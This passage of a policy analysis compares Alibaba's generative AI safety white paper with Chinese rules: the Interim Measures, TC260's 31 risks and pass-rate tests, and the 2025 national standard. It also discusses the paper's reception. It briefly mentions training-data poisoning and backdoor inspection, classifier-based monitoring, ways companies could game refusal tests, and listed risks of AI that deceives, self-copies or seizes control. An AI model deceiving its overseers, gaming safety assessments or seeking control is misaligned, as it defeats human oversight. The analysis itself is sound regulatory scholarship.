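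Gu and colleagues deal mostly with international rules. They propose a scientific panel under the United Nations, similar to the one on climate change, and shared platforms for testing models and exchanging information about risks. They also want countries to discuss recognising each other's test results, which would save exporters such as Alibaba from repeating the same tests in every market. In economic policy, they want governments to focus on basic research, education and skilled workers, and to leave computing power and data mainly to the market.

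### Whose interests the proposals serve

Many of these proposals would save Alibaba money or give it more influence over the rules. Looser limits on training data would lower its costs, and revising the rules often favours companies that can afford to take part each time. TC260 lists CESI and Alibaba Cloud among the drafters of its safety requirements for generative AI, along with Baidu and several universities.

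Shared responsibility can also shift the blame to others. Alibaba Cloud disclaims liability for its free generative models. It also reserves the right to withdraw them at any time, but withdrawing them does not affect copies people already have. Under its checklist for paying customers, *Best practices for generative AI compliance*, customers are compliant if they have switched on Alibaba Cloud's safeguards for user input. The company sells such safeguards as *AI Guardrails*. Selling them is not improper, but it gives the company a reason to prefer rules that make customers responsible for using them.

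Alibaba can argue that only developers can apply many of the controls. An outsider can't delete a telephone number from a private training collection or search a chatbot's logs for a forged notice. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT give a more technical case, the detection of planted examples in training data. Anyone with access to the data can look for examples that differ from the rest, but some methods compare how the model responds to normal and suspect examples, and these require the developer's help. Without such help, regulators would probably write bad engineering rules.

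This is a good argument for involving developers, but it doesn't support lighter liability. If only the developer can prevent a harm, that is a reason to make the developer pay for it, since nobody else can act on the incentive. The argument also doesn't show that developers should assess their own models. An outside tester could send a finished chatbot a thousand requests for forged official notices and count how many it writes, without seeing the training data or the model's parameters. Alibaba would have a stronger case for flexible rules if it let others run such tests and published the results.

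## Relation to Chinese rules, and reception

Chinese law already required many of these controls when the white paper appeared in December 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had issued the Interim Measures with six other central agencies in July of that year, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August.

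### What the Interim Measures cover

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Alibaba can therefore train and test a model in-house without complying with the Measures, though other laws, such as the personal information law, still apply. The exemption probably doesn't help much with a model meant for release, because Article 7 makes providers responsible for their training data. A company that trained on unlawful data would be responsible for it as soon as it launched the model.

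It is less clear how the rules treat sales to other businesses. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports organisations using generative AI internally and supplying it to one another. But Article 22 of the Measures counts a company as a provider even if it offers the service only through a programming interface, which is how Alibaba Cloud sells much of its AI.

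The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft had no exemption for research. It required generated content to be "true and accurate", so any hallucination could have been a breach, and it required providers to ensure that their training data was true. The final text instead calls for effective measures to improve both.

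The regulators also dropped a ban on profiling users, a requirement to check their real names and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, as Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* notes. Article 14 still requires providers to correct the model through measures such as further training, but without that deadline. Sun and Zeng therefore go too far when they suggest that providers now only have to stop, remove and report illegal content.

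Two other changes helped companies. The draft required a security assessment of every public service before launch, whereas Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase is vague, but a general-purpose chatbot probably qualifies. The final text also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, though it still refers to penalties under other laws. Article 6 promises to open up more public data for training. Fu and colleagues were still asking for this in their training-data paper for Alibaba.

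### Which controls the law already required

The table compares the Measures with the controls in Deng's slides, the closest available guide to those in the white paper.

| Subject | Interim Measures | Deng's controls | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Art. 7: lawful sources, no infringement, a legal basis for personal data, better quality | Collection, filtering, review, protection of personal information | Restates the duty and adds filtering as a method |
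| Annotators' labelling | Art. 8: clear rules, spot checks, staff training | Labelling and review | Restates the duty in less detail |
| Provider's responsibility | Art. 9: responsibility as producer of the content; agreement with users | User agreement | Restates only the agreement |
| User data | Art. 11: no unnecessary collection or illegal retention; deletion on request | Rules for collection, storage, use and deletion | Restates the duty |
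| Marking of output | Art. 12: labels on images, video and similar content | None listed | Falls short of the law |
| Illegal output | Art. 14: stop, remove, retrain and report; act against offending users | Content review, disposal, account management | Restates most of the duty but omits retraining |
| Assessment and filing | Art. 17: security assessment and algorithm filing for some services | Evaluation during training and at launch | Evaluates more widely but omits filing |
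| Plug-ins and supply chain | No specific duty | Security checks and supply-chain management | Goes beyond the law |

Most of Deng's list is therefore a plan for complying with the law, arranged by stage. The clearest additions to the legal requirements are the checks on plug-ins and suppliers. Deng's robustness tests also go beyond the wording of the Measures, which require a "safe, stable" service but don't specify a test for it. Fairness tests are closer to an existing duty, since Article 4 requires steps against discrimination, starting with algorithm design.

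The lack of labels in Deng's slides is surprising, because Alibaba was already using them. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, which had called for agile governance a month before Alibaba did, describes hidden watermarks in pictures from Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang image generator and Taobao's virtual fitting room. Alibaba had also given its chatbot and DingTalk documents watermarks that survive a screenshot. Deng may have left labels out because the slides were short.

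Article 9 partly settles who is responsible for generated content, which the white paper's call for shared governance left open. If a user asks a chatbot for a forged hospital notice, the chatbot's operator is responsible as a producer of the content, even though the user thought of it. Sun and Zeng conclude that a user agreement can't transfer all of this responsibility to the user. They also point out that the extent of the operator's duty is unclear, because the rules on content producers date from 2019 and were written for people who write and publish material themselves.

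The other duty missing from Deng's slides is algorithm filing. According to CAICT, a company must submit a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety, along with details of its data, model, risks and preventive measures. By November 2023 the CAC had issued filing numbers for 100 generative algorithms, 64 to service providers and 36 to companies that supplied them with technology. CAICT's examples include an algorithm from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, so Alibaba had probably explained many of its controls to the regulator before it described them to the public.

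### TC260's tests and its 31 risks

Article 17 calls for a security assessment but doesn't say what a service must achieve. TC260 supplied the figures, first in a draft of 11 October 2023 and then in its *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, dated 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the final document sets a clear standard for the assessment.

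A provider must not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" (a category in Chinese internet law for material that is undesirable but not banned). Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and 96% of them must be free of all the listed risks. To test the finished model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and checks the answers, at least 90% of which must pass. It repeats this test with keyword searches and again with a classifier.

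A 90% pass rate means that 100 in 1,000 answers may contain pornography, libel or worse. But the questions cover every listed risk, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

TC260 also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, ethnic groups and national heroes, where a cautious company would be most tempted to make its model refuse.

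The samples are small enough for luck to matter. A model with a true refusal rate of 94%, just below the limit, would refuse 282 of the minimum 300 questions on average and need 285 to pass. It would pass by chance more than a quarter of the time, and a company that drew three separate samples and reported the best would pass about 60% of the time. TC260 lets companies carry out the assessment themselves. The legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part must sign the report, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but nobody outside the company has to repeat the test.

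An answer passes if it contains none of 31 risks, which TC260 sorts into five classes.

| TC260's class | Number of risks | Nearest of Alibaba's four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Generated content |
| Discrimination | 9 | Generated content, with biased data under model security |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, but no clear place for unfair competition |
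| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Personal information for privacy, generated content for libel |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Generated content for falsehoods, none for unhelpful answers |

More than half of TC260's 31 risks are in its first two classes, whereas only one of Alibaba's four categories covers generated content. Alibaba's categories help an engineer find where a fault began, while TC260's are meant for an inspector, who has to be able to recognise each risk in a piece of text or a picture. TC260's list therefore has no entry for backdoors, poisoned data or stolen models, though TC260 deals with some of these elsewhere, in requirements for code audits and for monitoring malicious inputs.

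A list for inspecting single answers can also miss discrimination that shows only when answers are compared. Discrimination by region is one of the 31 risks, but a chatbot that ranks applicants from one province lower could still pass.

The February document also says providers should watch for long-term risks. It names AI that can deceive people or copy or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Deng's slides, from the same month, don't mention any of these risks. Alibaba Cloud helped draft the February document, so at least some of its staff knew that Chinese standards bodies took these dangers seriously. But the clause on long-term risks sets no test and calls only for attention and caution.

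### The later framework and the national standard

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, has a much wider classification. It lists 26 risks, half inherent in the technology and half arising from its use. It includes nearly everything in Alibaba's model security category, as well as hallucination, which is missing from Deng's language chart. It also covers flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it, a serious risk for Alibaba because other developers reuse its models so widely. The last ethical risk it lists is AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people.

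The framework is broad guidance, while the detailed tests became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The government issued it in April 2025, it took effect on 1 November, and it was the current version of the requirements in 2026. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade regulators another way. Two companion standards cover data annotation and the security of training data.

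CSET's translation shows that the 31 risks and the 90% pass rate are almost unchanged. New clauses require providers to inspect models regularly for backdoors and to protect models that run on a user's own device. These on-device models need a module that checks their output against a list of keywords, keeps safety logs and receives updates when the device is online. The module would bring some of Alibaba's external safeguards to models outside its data centres. It is unlikely to help when someone downloads a model's parameters and runs them with other software, since that person can leave the module out.

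The national standard is looser in some places. In 2024 TC260 had told providers to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, but the standard lets each provider choose and announce its own thresholds. The clause on deception, self-copying and weapons has no counterpart in the standard's requirements or its list of risks.

### Did the white paper influence these rules?

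The white paper can't have influenced the Interim Measures, which had already been in force for four months when it was published. Alibaba could have influenced them in other ways, such as by commenting on the April draft. Sun and Zeng think comments from industry and legal experts led to several of the changes to that draft. They name six companies, including Baidu and SenseTime but not Alibaba, though only as examples.

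TC260's full list of 31 risks was already in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) eleven weeks before the white paper's launch, so the list did not come from the white paper.

The white paper could have affected only what came later, starting with the changes between the October draft and the February document. Alibaba had a way to influence those changes, since CESI, which co-published the white paper, heads the list of 35 organisations that drafted the February document, and Alibaba Cloud is also on the list. Both also helped to draft the 2025 standard. But they could have made suggestions during drafting without a white paper, and Baidu, Huawei and Ant Group, which also took part, could have proposed the same engineering measures.

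One of the changes is a clause on supply chains, which the February document has and the October draft lacks. Deng also includes supply-chain management among the requirements that apply to the whole life cycle, but American restrictions on chip exports are a more likely explanation for the clause than Alibaba's influence. TC260 mainly wanted providers to assess whether their supplies of chips, software and computing power would be stable and continuous, while Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, in their joint report, focused on finding flaws in outside software. TC260's framework, from later that year, also mentions export restrictions when it discusses supply chains. The national standard later omitted the clause from its requirements.

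Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that the white paper influenced the rules. The 2024 framework calls for "agile governance", as the white paper did, but CAICT had used the term too. Showing influence convincingly would require drafting records, or a passage in the February document that follows the white paper's wording and has no other obvious source. Without such evidence, the safest conclusion is that Alibaba helped write the detailed rules and that the white paper's own contribution is unknown.

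### Reception

The earliest published reactions come from the launch seminar and are about AI in general. According to 环球网, Pan Enrong, a professor at Zhejiang University, told the audience that it was better to channel generative AI through quick, small steps than to block it out of imagined fears. This is good advice for faults that a company can correct after release, such as a chatbot's bad answers, but worse advice for models that people have already downloaded.

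Zhang Mi of Fudan University, who warned at the same event about a global race, was still optimistic that as testing improves, people will be able to write a set of safety rules and have models supervise other models. TC260's assessment already includes a modest version of this, since it uses a classifier to check a model's answers. It also requires people to check a sample of the same minimum size, which is wise because a classifier may miss the same things as the model it is checking. Zhang also hopes that models may one day align with human values of their own accord, but this is much more speculative, and 环球网 reports no evidence for it.

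Neither professor assesses the white paper in the quoted remarks. Zhang may not have been a complete outsider. The February document lists Fudan among the drafting organisations and a 张谧, the same characters as the professor's name, among the individual drafters. This is probably the same person, though the document doesn't give the drafters' employers.

The press coverage also gives the company's side. 环球网's article on the launch includes a long passage on Alibaba's cancer screening and quotes no critics. A year later, Liu's article on the third report presents Qian Lei's account of the safety measures without any outside test results to compare it with.

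环球网 described the white paper as China's first systematic specialist work on these risks, though several earlier documents come close to that description. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a white paper in September 2022 with a research institute of the online retailer JD. It examined applications, copyright disputes and false information, and advised government, industry, companies and society. CAICT's November 2023 report, subtitled "From Rules to Practice", covers filing, risk assessment and the tracing of generated content, along with the weaknesses of each. For assessment, the weaknesses it lists include too many competing standards and developers gaming the scores.

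The World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also from November, has a structure similar to the one 环球网 describes for the white paper. It covers technical progress, then opportunities and challenges, then governance around the world and a set of agreed positions, with an attachment on industrial applications. Three people from Alibaba Cloud were in its working group, so Alibaba probably knew about this one.

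The claim to be first can hold if each of its qualifications counts. The 2022 paper came before ChatGPT, the World Internet Conference's working group included foreign companies and standards bodies, and CAICT concentrated on tools for governing large models. TC260's October draft is the hardest to exclude, because it listed risks systematically and gave detailed instructions for dealing with them. One could object that a draft standard isn't a "specialist work", but then the claim would depend on little more than the choice of description.

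Gu and colleagues quote Alibaba's white paper with approval, but they wrote their paper for Alibaba and Tsinghua. CAICT, Alibaba's partner on the 2022 white paper, presents Alibaba's watermarks as an example of good practice, but it cites a web article and no test of its own. The image-safety comparison by Jiang, Li and colleagues is more useful because they tested the model itself. However, their result covers only one version of one model, and it can't show which of Alibaba's controls was responsible.
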